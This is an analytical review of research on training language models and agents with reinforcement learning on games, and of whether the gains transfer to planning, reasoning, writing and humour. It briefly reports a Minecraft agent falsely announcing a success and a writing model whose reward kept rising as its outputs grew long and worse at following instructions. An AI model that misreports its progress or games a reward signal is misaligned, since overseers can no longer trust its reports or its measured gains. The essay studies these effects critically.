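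Better grid reading can't explain the WebShop gain, but the gain is fragile. An appendix to *lmgame-Bench* reports that the untrained model scores 37.9 on WebShop with a different prompt, about twice what the Sokoban-trained copy scored with the original one. Changing the prompt therefore helped more than training on the game. The original prompts used the same format as the training, so familiarity with that format may have helped the trained copies.

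The comparison also lacks a copy trained on something other than games. Scores on BIRD fell by 7.5 points after training on Sokoban and by 5.2 after Tetris, which suggests that training on a narrow game can make a model worse at useful work. The Sokoban copy scored only 24.2 on the kind of puzzle it had practised, so it had not learned to plan very well even there.

### Raising the turn limit in stages

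Another way to deal with length is to start with short episodes. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) limit the number of turns a model may take and raise the limit as training proceeds. The model first learns to finish simple tasks quickly, then has more turns to explore.

Xi and colleagues tested this idea on Deep Search, where a model answers questions using a search engine. With a limit of ten turns from the start, the model improved quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of five, it improved steadily and then plateaued. Raising the limit during training gave the best final result. They attribute the collapse to noisy rewards, the difficulty of assigning credit, and habits that happened to coincide with success. These problems evidently arise in tasks much shorter than 100 steps.

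Qwen2.5-7B was trained in five environments, including TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects; BabyAI, a simple grid world; and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Another, WebArena, has realistic websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary RL | Rising turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |
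| Deep Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Most of the improvement came from RL itself, and the rising limit added 2 to 6.5 points. The gains were largest in the three simulated worlds, where rules are clear and actions have predictable effects, and smaller on the websites and in search. This is a reason for caution about extrapolating from games to office work, since even direct training on the messier tasks helped less.

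TextCraft gives the clearest sign that a model got better at setting subgoals. In its harder tasks, the player has to make the ingredients before making the final object. On tasks with three layers of recipes, the untrained model never succeeded, while the model trained with the rising limit solved 76%. On tasks with four layers, the score rose from zero to 33%, but the percentages fit a test with only three such tasks, so this was probably a single success.

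Xi and colleagues also give examples of the trained model recovering better from failure. Asked to subscribe to a popular forum post, the untrained model clicked the same useless piece of text until it ran out of turns, although the site showed after each click that nothing had changed. The trained model reached a "Page not found" error, went back, used the search box and finished the task. These are selected cases, and other examples show the trained model's weaknesses. It sometimes kept clicking and scrolling after reaching the right page, and when an experiment in SciWorld went wrong, it answered from memory instead of fixing the procedure.

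These scores come from the kinds of task that the models trained on, so they aren't evidence of transfer from games. Xi and colleagues say that their agents do well "within in-domain settings" and leave adaptation to new environments for future work. A trainer could use their existing software to test for transfer by training one copy of a model only on TextCraft and another only on Deep Search, then comparing both on WebArena.

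### Diplomacy and customer support

Duffy makes the boldest claim that training on a long game transfers to other tasks. Good Start Labs trained Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those in the academic studies, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. Duffy reports that it improved by "over 10 percent" on other games, such as Hanabi and the word puzzle Wordle. The model also did better on Tau2, which tests customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial tasks such as monitoring and maintaining equipment.

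These are suitable tests of the claim. A customer support agent has to keep track of a conversation, look things up and change course when the customer's request changes. Duffy argues that Diplomacy requires the same skills: following the context, handling shifting priorities and communicating strategically.

However, Duffy announces the result without the details that a reader would need to judge it:

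- The scores before and after training are missing for all four tests, so the gain on Tau2 could be one point or twenty.
- "Over 10 percent" could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 50% to 55%.
- He mentions no repeated training runs and no estimate of chance variation.
- He describes no comparison with a copy trained on other material, or on Diplomacy with random rewards.
- It is unclear how many other tests the company ran, and whether the model got worse on any of them.

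The nearest thing to a technical report is the company's page for a downloadable model, *Diplomacy RL*. Good Start Labs says it trained this model with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and the published version comes from the 25th update. The base model and the game match Duffy's account, so this is probably the same model or a closely related one. A few dozen updates could plausibly change a model's behaviour, but with so few, the result of a single run may depend a lot on luck.

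*Democratizing Diplomacy*, the company's research paper on the game, doesn't fill the gap. In it, Duffy, Paech and colleagues present software for testing language models that have had no special training. They also mention that Diplomacy matches have high variance, which is a good reason to repeat any experiment that depends on them.

If the gains on Tau2 and AssetOpsBench are real, better planning is only one possible cause. The model played Diplomacy through tools, and customer support agents also use tools, for example to look up a booking, so a model that makes fewer tool errors would do better at both. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how agents change during RL in a negotiation game, supports this possibility. Its hypotheses about the effects of training include fewer tool errors, as well as more offers of explicit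 exchanges and more formal non-aggression pacts, though the pacts presumably would not help a customer support agent.

Good Start Labs could separate these explanations by training a second copy of the model on simple tasks that use the same tools but need no strategy. If that copy improved as much on Tau2, practice with tools would be enough to explain the result.

### General-purpose agents that finish long games

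Recent models can finish very long games without being trained specifically for them. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes how four copies of a Google model killed the Ender Dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, and their characters died 605 times. At Google's introductory prices, the run would have cost about $520.

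Each agent controlled its character by writing a short program, such as one to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby. It then read a text report of the result, without seeing the screen, and wrote the next program. The agents' instructions gave the goal in one paragraph and contained no strategy for the game.

The record shows all four parts of planning. The agents proposed a division of labour after ten minutes, and within two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, the dimension with some of the materials they needed. They kept shared notes of locations and lessons. One agent found a fault in the crafting software after 19 minutes, and all four agents included its fix in their later programs, 655 in total. Another agent announced a success that had not happened and corrected itself two minutes later.

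The agents were slowest to revise their plan during the final fight. The dragon killed them 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health. One agent pointed this out about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the team had opened the portal to the dragon. The agent worked out that the players could pile up dirt to reach the crystals. The team then destroyed all ten in under five hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

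This success depended on the agents' ability to recover from errors, which ended 22% of their programs. If every error had been fatal, they would have had less than a 1% chance of getting through 20 programs. Minecraft is forgiving because a dead player returns to life and can often collect what it dropped. Mistakes are harder to recover from in Sokoban, or in work where they can delete a customer's data.

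Faldor and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that they report a single run on the Easy setting. The software gave the agents exact information about the surrounding blocks, even those behind solid rock, and planned their walking routes. Argon had also learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. They mention two other recent dragon kills by AI systems. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on the Normal setting with 37 ready-made tools.

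In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a puzzle game about moving through three-dimensional rooms. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, and cost $571 at list prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. An enthusiast called CozyBlaze set it up and warned against treating it as a benchmark. The game was paused while the model was thinking, and the model received the player's position along with screenshots. Only about two hours were active play, according to the technology site tbreak. Portal is also a familiar game, as tbreak points out, and its puzzles have been explained online many times, so Astra may have remembered some solutions.

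The same model did worse in a 141-hour Minecraft test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any earlier AI system in that test, then put its most valuable items in a chest. A Creeper, an exploding monster, destroyed the chest and the bed that marked where the player would return after dying. When Astra later discovered the loss, it spent several hours farming potatoes. This is more simply described as a failure to form a new plan after the old one collapsed, though the article compares it to a human loss of motivation. The agents in the Google run recovered from losses better, but there were four of them and they could rescue each other's belongings.

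These runs are good evidence that current models can plan over thousands of steps, but not that playing games gave them this ability. Faldor and colleagues describe Argon as a general-purpose coding agent, and its agents used the same tools and memory in Minecraft as they do for software work. Writing software also requires dividing up a problem, keeping notes, finding errors and trying again. The agents may therefore have carried skills from programming into the game, the reverse of the transfer that sellers of games propose.

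Google or OpenAI may also have used games somewhere in training, and this may have helped. As with Arcee's Trinity, only a comparison with a version trained without games would show whether it did. The Minecraft run does suggest that a model can become a capable planner without training built around Minecraft. The commercial case for games then depends on whether they add something that practice on long programming tasks does not.

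### How the harness changes the score

In all of these runs, part of the planning happened outside the model, in the software around it, called the harness. The harness controls what the model sees and remembers and which actions it can take. Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured the harness's effect in Craftax, the survival game with nine floors, without training the models further.

The Basic harness gave the model the instructions and the conversation so far. The Guided Memory harness kept a short record of plans, landmarks and recent actions, which it updated through separate calls to the model. It also added advice for the current floor. With the Basic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off at about 11% of the maximum reward as it was allowed more reasoning. With Guided Memory, it reached 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting.

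At a slightly lower reasoning setting, the richer harness raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score, made little difference to Sol's and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's. Each average comes from five games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Guided Memory also gave advice for each floor, so it supplied some strategy as well as memory. Using a stronger model made a bigger difference than either harness, as GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% in a single game with Guided Memory.

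Memory alone can greatly change how well a model plays. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on them with two harnesses. One carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep, while the other also preserved its earlier reasoning. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. At medium, it scored 38.6% and 98.4%. The weights were identical, so anyone who saw only the lower scores would have badly underestimated how well the model could plan.

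A harness can also show that an apparent planning failure has another cause. In the *lmgame-Bench* tests, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.3 at Sokoban when it worked from pictures. Adding a record of past moves didn't change the score, but replacing the pictures with a written list of objects and positions raised it to 5.3. The model had trouble seeing the board and could plan better than its first score suggested.

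Studies of transfer therefore need to test the model in the same harness before and after training, and preferably in several harnesses. If a model learns from a long game to write down its plans, it might then do much better at customer support in a harness that keeps only its own notes, but no better in one that already preserves its reasoning. The training would have taught it a useful skill, but a buyer could get the same benefit by switching to the second harness.

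## Does training on more varied games help?

Most of the trained models in the previous section learned from a single game, so they could raise their scores by learning things that are true only in that game. Training on many games should make this harder. Agents trained on many video games can now get through long stretches of games they have never seen, but few experiments separate the effect of variety from that of more data or a better starting model. Small language models trained on two or three games have usually done little better than those trained on one.

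### How variety could help

Training on varied games reinforces general habits, such as considering each possible reply, more often than rules that help in only one game. The rule that a King beats a Queen, the kind that Feng and colleagues blame for poor transfer, helps in Kuhn Poker but not in noughts and crosses. If a trainer divides play equally among 100 games, a rule that helps in only one game is useful in 1% of episodes, while a habit that works in every game is useful in all of them.

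A model trained on more varied games can still rely on tricks, because with billions of weights it could learn a separate one for each game and use the prompt to tell which applies. Variety favours a general skill only when that skill is easier to learn than all the tricks together, which becomes more likely as the number of games grows.

Different games can also teach different skills. In the ViGaL experiments, Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and Rotation helped more with questions about angles. A few games chosen to cover the skills a trainer wants may therefore work better than many similar games.

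### Why a hundred games may not be enough

Even a hundred games may share features that real work lacks, such as complete rules, a clear ending and a score. A model could learn to try actions freely because every game restarts after a defeat. That habit would be dangerous in a company's live database, but training on all hundred games would not remove it, and adding more games of the same sort would strengthen it.

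Different games can also reward conflicting behaviour. Poker rewards a player for misleading the opponent, while Hanabi rewards clear hints to a partner. A model can learn to behave differently in each, but training on either game changes the same weights, so progress in one may undo progress in the other. Video game controls can conflict too, since a key that makes the character jump in one game may open a menu in another. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that a new game can change what an action means as well as the goal and the appearance.

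Agents that play many games may play each of them less well. According to *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a study of Minecraft agents, policies trained on several games often become less precise in their controls and less reliable over long tasks.

### Procgen and XLand

OpenAI's Procgen, released in 2019, is a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. It tests a modest form of variety, since researchers train an agent on some levels of a game and test it on others. Agents trained on few levels did well on those and badly on new ones. They needed hundreds of levels, and in some games thousands, to close most of the gap.

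Each agent was still trained and tested on a single game. It had learned to handle new layouts, but the goal and controls stayed the same. The survey therefore distinguishes success on new levels from transfer to a new game.

DeepMind went further in 2021 with XLand, a system that generates both the rules of a game and the 3D world in which agents play it. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps across about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind then tested the agents on games kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents managed to take part in all of them except a handful of generated games that were impossible even for people.

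The XLand agents often seemed to experiment, changing things around them until they reached a rewarding state, and they sometimes used objects as ramps or to block an opponent's view. Variety should encourage this sort of general behaviour. But taking part in a game is a low standard, and all the games came from one generator, with the same kinds of objects and movement. XLand shows that an agent can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it couldn't show whether the agent would cope with a spreadsheet, or even with another developer's video game.

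### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays commercial video games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team trained it on three research environments and seven commercial games, including the space exploration game No Man's Sky and the Viking survival game Valheim (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*).

They started from a Gemini model and fine-tuned it mostly on recordings of people playing, paired with written instructions. They mixed in ordinary non-game training data, which they found crucial for keeping the model's conversational and reasoning abilities. They then trained it with RL on tasks that a program could check, such as collecting a particular object.

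In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, though it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. SIMA Team then tested it on two games kept out of training, Minecraft (50 tasks) and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024. ASKA is the better test of transfer because Gemini's training data probably contained far less about it. SIMA 2 completed non-trivial tasks in unfamiliar games, but ASKA has much in common with the training games, including tools, crafting, building and menus, so success there shows transfer only to a fairly similar game.

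Google DeepMind (2025) compared SIMA 1's and SIMA 2's success in ASKA and Minecraft, but the results can't show what variety contributes. Only one of SIMA 2's ten training environments, Space Engineers, was new since SIMA 1. A much larger change was the use of Gemini as SIMA 2's core, whereas SIMA 1 had learned the meaning of its instructions from gameplay data alone. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French or Mandarin although all its gameplay training was in English, so some of its flexibility clearly came from Gemini.

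The game researcher Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded. If so, training on varied games may help only when the starting model is already capable.

### Lumine 2 and 134 games

Lumine 2, released in December 2026 by a team led by Weihao Tan at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, trained on a much larger collection of games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, an average of about 75 hours per game. The agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large role-playing game, in 23.7 hours.

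Lumine 2 also completed the story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was not in its training data, and made hours of progress in other games it had not been trained on, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that the team tested it on 35 games, 14 of them absent from training. He adds that the published material gives no success rates for individual games and no count of retries. The completion times therefore show that the agent can finish a game, but not how often it succeeds.

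Phantom Liberty is new content in a game the agent knew well, with the same controls and combat. Similarly, another agent's success rates on two side quests kept out of training rose after RL, from 34.4% to 80.0% and from 47.9% to 83.6%. The survey classes this as generalisation to new tasks in a familiar game.

Lumine 2's progress in a different game, Honkai: Star Rail, is weak evidence for the value of its additional training games, because an earlier agent had already made progress there after training on much less variety. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the first version, trained on Genshin Impact, finished the five-hour opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail and a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves without further training. The three games resemble one another, and the same company made Genshin Impact and Honkai: Star Rail.

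However, a Japanese news report, *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない* (Kaneko, 2026), describes an AI that learned from 1,600 hours of Minecraft and did not get better at other games. Minecraft contains many different activities, but they all share one set of controls and one visual style. The most likely explanation for the differing results is that one game prepares an agent for others that look and play like it. A larger collection would then help mainly by making it more likely that a new game resembles one the agent has trained on.

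Lumine 2's remaining failures fit this explanation. Zou reports that controlling the character is no longer the main difficulty, and that the recurring failures involve memory and in-context learning, which means picking up something new during play without changing the weights. The agent keeps 24 seconds of recent history and a few minutes of older episodes, which is very little for a game that lasts a day. Learning unfamiliar rules during play is also what training on 134 games was supposed to encourage.

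### Pretraining on many games

*NitroGen* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. It trained a model to imitate play from 40,000 hours of public videos covering more than 1,000 games, then fine-tuned it on games it had not seen. The model did up to 52% better than one trained from scratch with the same fine-tuning data and computation. That is the relative improvement in the best case, so it could be a rise from 25% to 38%. The experiment also compares pretraining on many games with no pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of variety. A model pretrained on 40,000 hours of ten games might have done as well.

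NitroGen's advantage appeared after practice on the new game, so a test without practice would not have shown it. This may be the more useful kind of transfer for a buyer who plans to train the model further.

Generated games can supply variety too. *Player-1* (2026) describes an agent that was trained on synthetic experience and could walk the streets, get into a car and drive in Watch Dogs 2, a commercial game it had not trained on. These are basic controls, and finishing the game's missions would take much more.

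Training on a large amount of play doesn't guarantee any of this. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) tested Open-P2P, a policy trained on more than 8,300 hours of human play, on five games made for the study. It averaged 0.037, while the general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.463 and 0.328. Open-P2P is far smaller than those models, with 1.2 billion weights in the version tested for *Player-1*, so the result reflects its size as much as its training. But it fits the Minecraft run by Gemini agents, in which a model without special training for the game used skills learned elsewhere.

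### One game or three in language models

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker alone and another on three games. The average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% before training to 43.4% for the poker copy and 44.5% for the three-game copy. Kuhn Poker, which uses only three cards, therefore produced about 90% of the gain that the three games did. The three-game copy did better on most of the benchmarks, but the poker copy scored higher on AIME 2025, by 15.6% to 13.3%.

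The difference of 1.1 points is small, but it may be real, since it is about twice the spread between the three repeated runs of the three-game training. Variety mattered slightly more for the copies that learned by imitating recorded games, which reached 37.4% with poker and 39.7% with all three games.

STRATAGEM uses the same three games, and training on all three gave the best results on six of nine benchmarks, which is also a modest advantage. GlyphBench used far more variety, with 100 game tasks, but compared them with mathematics and code rather than with a smaller set of games.

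These differences may be small because game training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If training on poker already gets the model to lay out each case and finish its answers, adding noughts and crosses would help little. Variety would matter more if the games had to teach a skill the model lacked.

### GIFT: mathematics and three games

In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied training on a mixture of games and mathematics in more detail. They compared mathematics problems to school lessons, and games to informal learning through experience and feedback. Their games were noughts and crosses; matrix games, in which two players each choose an option and a table gives their payoffs; and Who's the Spy, a party game in which players describe a secret word and vote on who has been given a different one.

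They used GRPO to train two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They averaged each model's scores on four tests outside the training tasks: MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects; CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence using given words; and SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations.

The simplest way to combine four tasks is to put them in one batch and make a single update. Lyu and colleagues argue that this blurs the training signal, because the tasks differ in how often they give a reward, how long the episodes are and how far the model has progressed on each. Suppose the average reward is 0.8 in mathematics and 0.2 in Who's the Spy, and training subtracts the overall average of 0.5 from both. A typical mathematics answer then gets an advantage of 0.3 and a typical game gets −0.3, even though each is only average for its task.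 SPIRAL's separate baselines for each game and role prevent this kind of error.

The tasks can also conflict directly. If η is the learning rate and gᵢ the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) for task i, the mixed update is

θ′ = θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

If two of these gradients point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Lyu and colleagues therefore update the model on one task at a time, starting each update from the weights the previous one produced. They call this method Coordinated Subtask Training (CST).

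This differs from the mixed update because the second task's gradient is calculated after the first task has already changed the weights. For two tasks, the result is approximately

θ′ = θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

The matrix H₂ describes how the second task's gradient changes as the weights move. If the order of the tasks varies, the last term averages to ½η²∇(g₁·g₂). The product g₁·g₂ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. The term therefore nudges the model towards weights where progress on one task also helps the other.

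The nudge may be very weak, since η² is tiny when the learning rate η is about one millionth, as in SPIRAL. CST also makes four updates for every one in mixed training, so it may change the model more. Repeating the mixed training with a higher learning rate would help rule out this explanation.

On the smaller model, CST's benefit comes mostly from updating on each task in turn, rather than from avoiding blurred averages. Lyu and colleagues tested this by keeping the single update but calculating the advantages separately for each task. With mathematics and matrix games, the average score was 34.8%, compared with 33.5% for ordinary mixing and 39.0% for CST. With noughts and crosses added, the three scores were 38.2%, 38.5% and 41.1%. Updating in turn could help either because the gradients conflict less or because there are more updates.

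### GIFT's results recalculated

Lyu and colleagues report that games and CST raised the larger model's average from 42.00% with mathematics alone to 57.39%, a gain of more than 15 points. The 42.00% is an arithmetic error in the version of the paper online in June 2026. The four scores being averaged are 66.51, 32.45, 35.18 and 75.90, which give 52.51%, so the gain is 4.9 points. The paper also gives the untrained smaller model's average as 27.10 instead of 21.70.

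The corrected averages, in percent, are:

| Training | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 53.4 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 | 52.5 |
| Matrix games | 33.9 | 55.0 |
| Noughts and crosses | 35.0 | 56.3 |
| Who's the Spy | 35.3 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics and all three games, mixed | 38.5 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics and all three games, CST | 40.8 | 57.4 |

For the larger model, training on noughts and crosses alone came within 1.1 points of the full programme and did slightly better on three of the four tests. The full programme led only because of CommonGen, where it scored 37.2% against 28.9%. Training on mathematics alone had already raised the CommonGen score from 26.4% to 35.2%, so the lead may come more from the mathematics than from the variety of games.

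The results with CST give some support to adding games one at a time. The larger model's average rose from 54.4% with mathematics and one game to 56.2% with two games and 57.4% with three. The smaller model's average rose from 39.0% to 41.1% with the second game, then fell slightly to 40.8% with the third. How a trainer combines the games can matter more than the number of games, since with ordinary mixing the larger model scored slightly below its untrained level even with all three.

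The smaller model's results also show that games can interfere with each other. On MATH-500, it scored 17.2% before training, 19.2% after matrix games and 22.4% after noughts and crosses. When it trained on both games without mathematics, its score fell to about 10%, whether the games were mixed within updates or kept in separate ones. With separate updates, adding mathematics raised the score to 36.8%, well above the best result from games alone.

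Much of the large gain on SocialIQA in the table probably comes from the model just learning to give a usable answer. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score 33%, but the untrained model scored only 27.6%. It scored more than 60% after each of the training programmes in the table.

The gains don't obviously come from better play either. The larger model won 40% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini-2.5-Flash before training and 78% after training on that game alone. The copy trained on the full programme with CST won only 36%, but it had the best average on the four outside tests. The results tables include no copy trained on random rewards.

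## Can word games and party games improve writing and humour?

A game program can't directly reward good writing or humour, because no fixed rule can identify them. A designer can instead reward something countable that seems related to good writing, such as how many words a player guesses from a clue, or let people vote. One study that trained models on a word game found small gains on creativity tests, but it lacked the controls needed to show that the game caused them. Researchers have also used votes from a party game to test models' taste in jokes, but a search in December 2026 found no study that trained a model on such votes and then tested its humour outside the game.

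### Training on Codenames

Codenames is a word-association game in which two teams share a board of words. Each team's spymaster knows which words belong to the team and gives a one-word clue that should lead teammates to several of them, but not to the other team's words. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, give the example of "platform", which could link a chair, an altar and a stage. They chose the game because giving a good clue requires thinking of many remote associations and settling on the one that fits, two abilities that psychologists connect with creativity.

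They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, on a simplified version made up of single turns. In half of the 3,680 training examples, the model wrote a clue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed, then saw the shuffled board and guessed. In the other half, the model did the guessing from a ready-made clue. Both tasks used the same reward:

r = (targets guessed ÷ all targets) − (wrong words guessed ÷ all wrong words) − (guesses not on the board ÷ all guesses)

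If the board has four target words and three words that belong to the other team, and the guesser names three targets and one wrong word, the reward is 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42. The reward is 1 for naming every target and no other words, and −1 for a reply that breaks the rules, such as a clue that is already on the board. The training used a version of GRPO with 32 attempts at each example.

The formula is fixed, but the reward for a clue still depends on Gemini. A clever clue gets little reward if people would understand it but Gemini wouldn't. The model may therefore learn Gemini's associations, much as a model trained against a fixed opponent may learn that opponent's weaknesses.

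The boards also demand less imagination than those in the real game, where a player may have to link words from different topics, such as "chair", "altar" and "stage". Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus list common and rare words for about 1,000 topics, then usually drew each team's words from a single topic. If the targets are "tide", "wave" and "salt", the model can name the topic, "ocean". On the hardest boards, some targets come from the other team's topic, but the model may leave those out of its clue.

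### Results on ten creativity tests

Deshpande and colleagues tested the models before and after training on ten tasks:

- thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object
- listing ten words that are as different from one another as possible
- finding one word that goes with three others
- Connections, a New York Times puzzle about sorting 16 words into four groups
- interpreting metaphors
- explaining captions from the New Yorker's cartoon contest and matching them to their cartoons
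- MacGyver, which asks for solutions to practical problems with a limited set of tools
- rating how strongly words are associated with concepts
- writing a five-sentence story that includes three given words
- writing a 1,000-word story from an outline

They also ran four reasoning tests. Some of the results, before and after training:

| Test | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
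| Short stories, creativity (out of 5) | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Long stories (out of 100) | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
| Distinct words in the lists (%) | 20.1 → 10.1 | 15.8 → 10.6 | 25.9 → 28.3 |
| Finding the linking word (%) | 5.5 → 5.9 | 11.4 → 12.5 | 34.3 → 35.1 |
| Matching captions (%) | 40.6 → 43.3 | 53.6 → 53.9 | 57.1 → 59.6 |
| Connections fully solved (%) | 11.5 → 11.7 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 50.8 → 47.2 |
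| AIME 2024 (%) | 43.3 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 66.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (%) | 41.4 → 47.0 | 52.5 → 54.5 | 61.1 → 59.1 |

The largest model improved on eight of the ten creativity tests, all except unusual uses and Connections. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time. Most of the gains were very small. On the linking-word test, for example, the model solved 95 of 271 puzzles, up from 93.

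Deshpande and colleagues describe this model's loss in reasoning ability as minor. The model's score fell by two points on GPQA-Diamond and by less than a tenth of a point on GSM8K, and stayed the same on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024 it solved 20 of the 30 problems, down from 24, which is a large drop but on a small test.

They conclude that training improved the two smaller models' reasoning but made them less creative. The smallest model clearly improved at reasoning, with higher scores on all four tests. The evidence for a loss of creativity is weaker, since the smallest model improved on 14 of the 23 creativity measures and the middle one on 12. Both models' output did become less varied. Across 100 lists of ten words, the smallest model used about 200 different words before training and 100 afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found a similar narrowing when RL on mathematics made a model rely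 on fewer strategies.

The largest model's decline on Connections is a bad sign because Connections is one of the tests most like Codenames, so any improvement in word association should have appeared there first. Deshpande and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking. The trained model broke the rules by putting a word in more than one group 17 times, compared with 7 for the untrained model, and both solved 27.3% of the puzzles with written reasoning turned off. But with reasoning on, the trained model solved 23 fewer puzzles than the untrained one, so the ten extra violations probably explain less than half of the decline.

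### How much the tests measure writing

Only two of the ten tests ask for stories. The largest model gained 0.19 points on the short stories, measured on 70 stories based on seven sets of words. On the long stories, which are closest to what people usually mean by creative writing, its score rose by only 0.6 points out of 100. The smaller models gained 0.3 and 0.4 points on the long stories, so it is also hard to say that they became worse writers.

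A language model graded the stories. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader, but the grading instructions in the appendix name Gemini 2.5 Flash for the short stories. If Gemini graded them, the same model helped to set the rewards during training and to judge the training's effect.

The humour tests don't require models to write jokes. In the matching test, a model picks a cartoon's caption from five, four of which come from other cartoons, so it can succeed by noticing which caption mentions things in the cartoon. A model that explains a joke well may still be unable to write one. CommonGen, the sentence-writing test on which the GIFT models improved, is similarly limited because it only requires a sentence containing certain words.

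It is also unclear what caused the gains. Deshpande and colleagues did not train copies of the models on another task or with random rewards for comparison, and they report no repeated runs. During training, they prompted the models to reason in five steps, including a check for errors. They acknowledge that RL itself or this format, rather than word association, could explain part of the gains.

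### Rewarding the prose itself

A trainer who wants better prose can have a model judge it instead of using a game. There is then no fixed rule for deciding what is good, but the reward depends on the text the trainer wants to improve.

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) turned writing into something like a contest. A judge model, Qwen-Plus, compared the trained model's text with a reference text on the same subject, and the reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The first reference was about as good as the model's own writing. Whenever the model beat a reference, a stronger one replaced it, so the opponent improved with the model, as in self-play. When the model faced the best references from the start, it rarely won, and its score on WritingBench, a set of about 1,000 writing requests, ended at 82.5, below the 83.7 it had scored without RL.

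With the gradually improving references, the score of a Qwen model with seven billion weights on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 70.2 to 73.2, and that of a Llama model with eight billion weights rose from 77.7 to 82.7. Lei and colleagues used different judge models for testing than for training. In human comparisons of texts written for 100 prompts, the RL-trained models also won more often than the best models trained only by imitation. These checks make it less likely that the models had only learned to write what one judge model scores highly.

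The training also raised the Qwen model's score on questions about very long documents from 27.6% to 31.8%, although the model had practised writing long texts, not reading them. Part of this gain was a recovery, because the earlier imitation training had lowered the score from the original model's 29.6%.

A judge's preferences can also lead training astray. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained a writing reward model on 200,000 examples in which people had picked the better of two texts. Such a model gives each text a score, r, so that the probability of a person preferring text A to text B is approximately

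P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. When Liao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these scores alone, the rewards kept rising while the average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. The Qwen model became worse at following instructions such as word limits, and its score on one test of complex instructions fell from 74.8% to 68.4%.

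Rewarding only the requirements that a checker could verify raised the score for complex instructions to 83.9% but lowered the score for writing quality from 6.14 to 5.73 out of 10. A model trained on any game that rewards something countable instead of quality may likewise get better at what is counted and worse at writing.

Liao and colleagues combined the two rewards by subtracting enough from the score of any rule-breaking text to put it below the group's average. Suppose three texts score 9, 8 and 2, and the one with 8 exceeds the word limit. Subtracting 4 lowers its score to 4 and the group's average to 5, so training discourages that text despite its good prose. The model trained this way scored 7.93 for writing quality and 79.0% for complex instructions, better than the untrained model on both.

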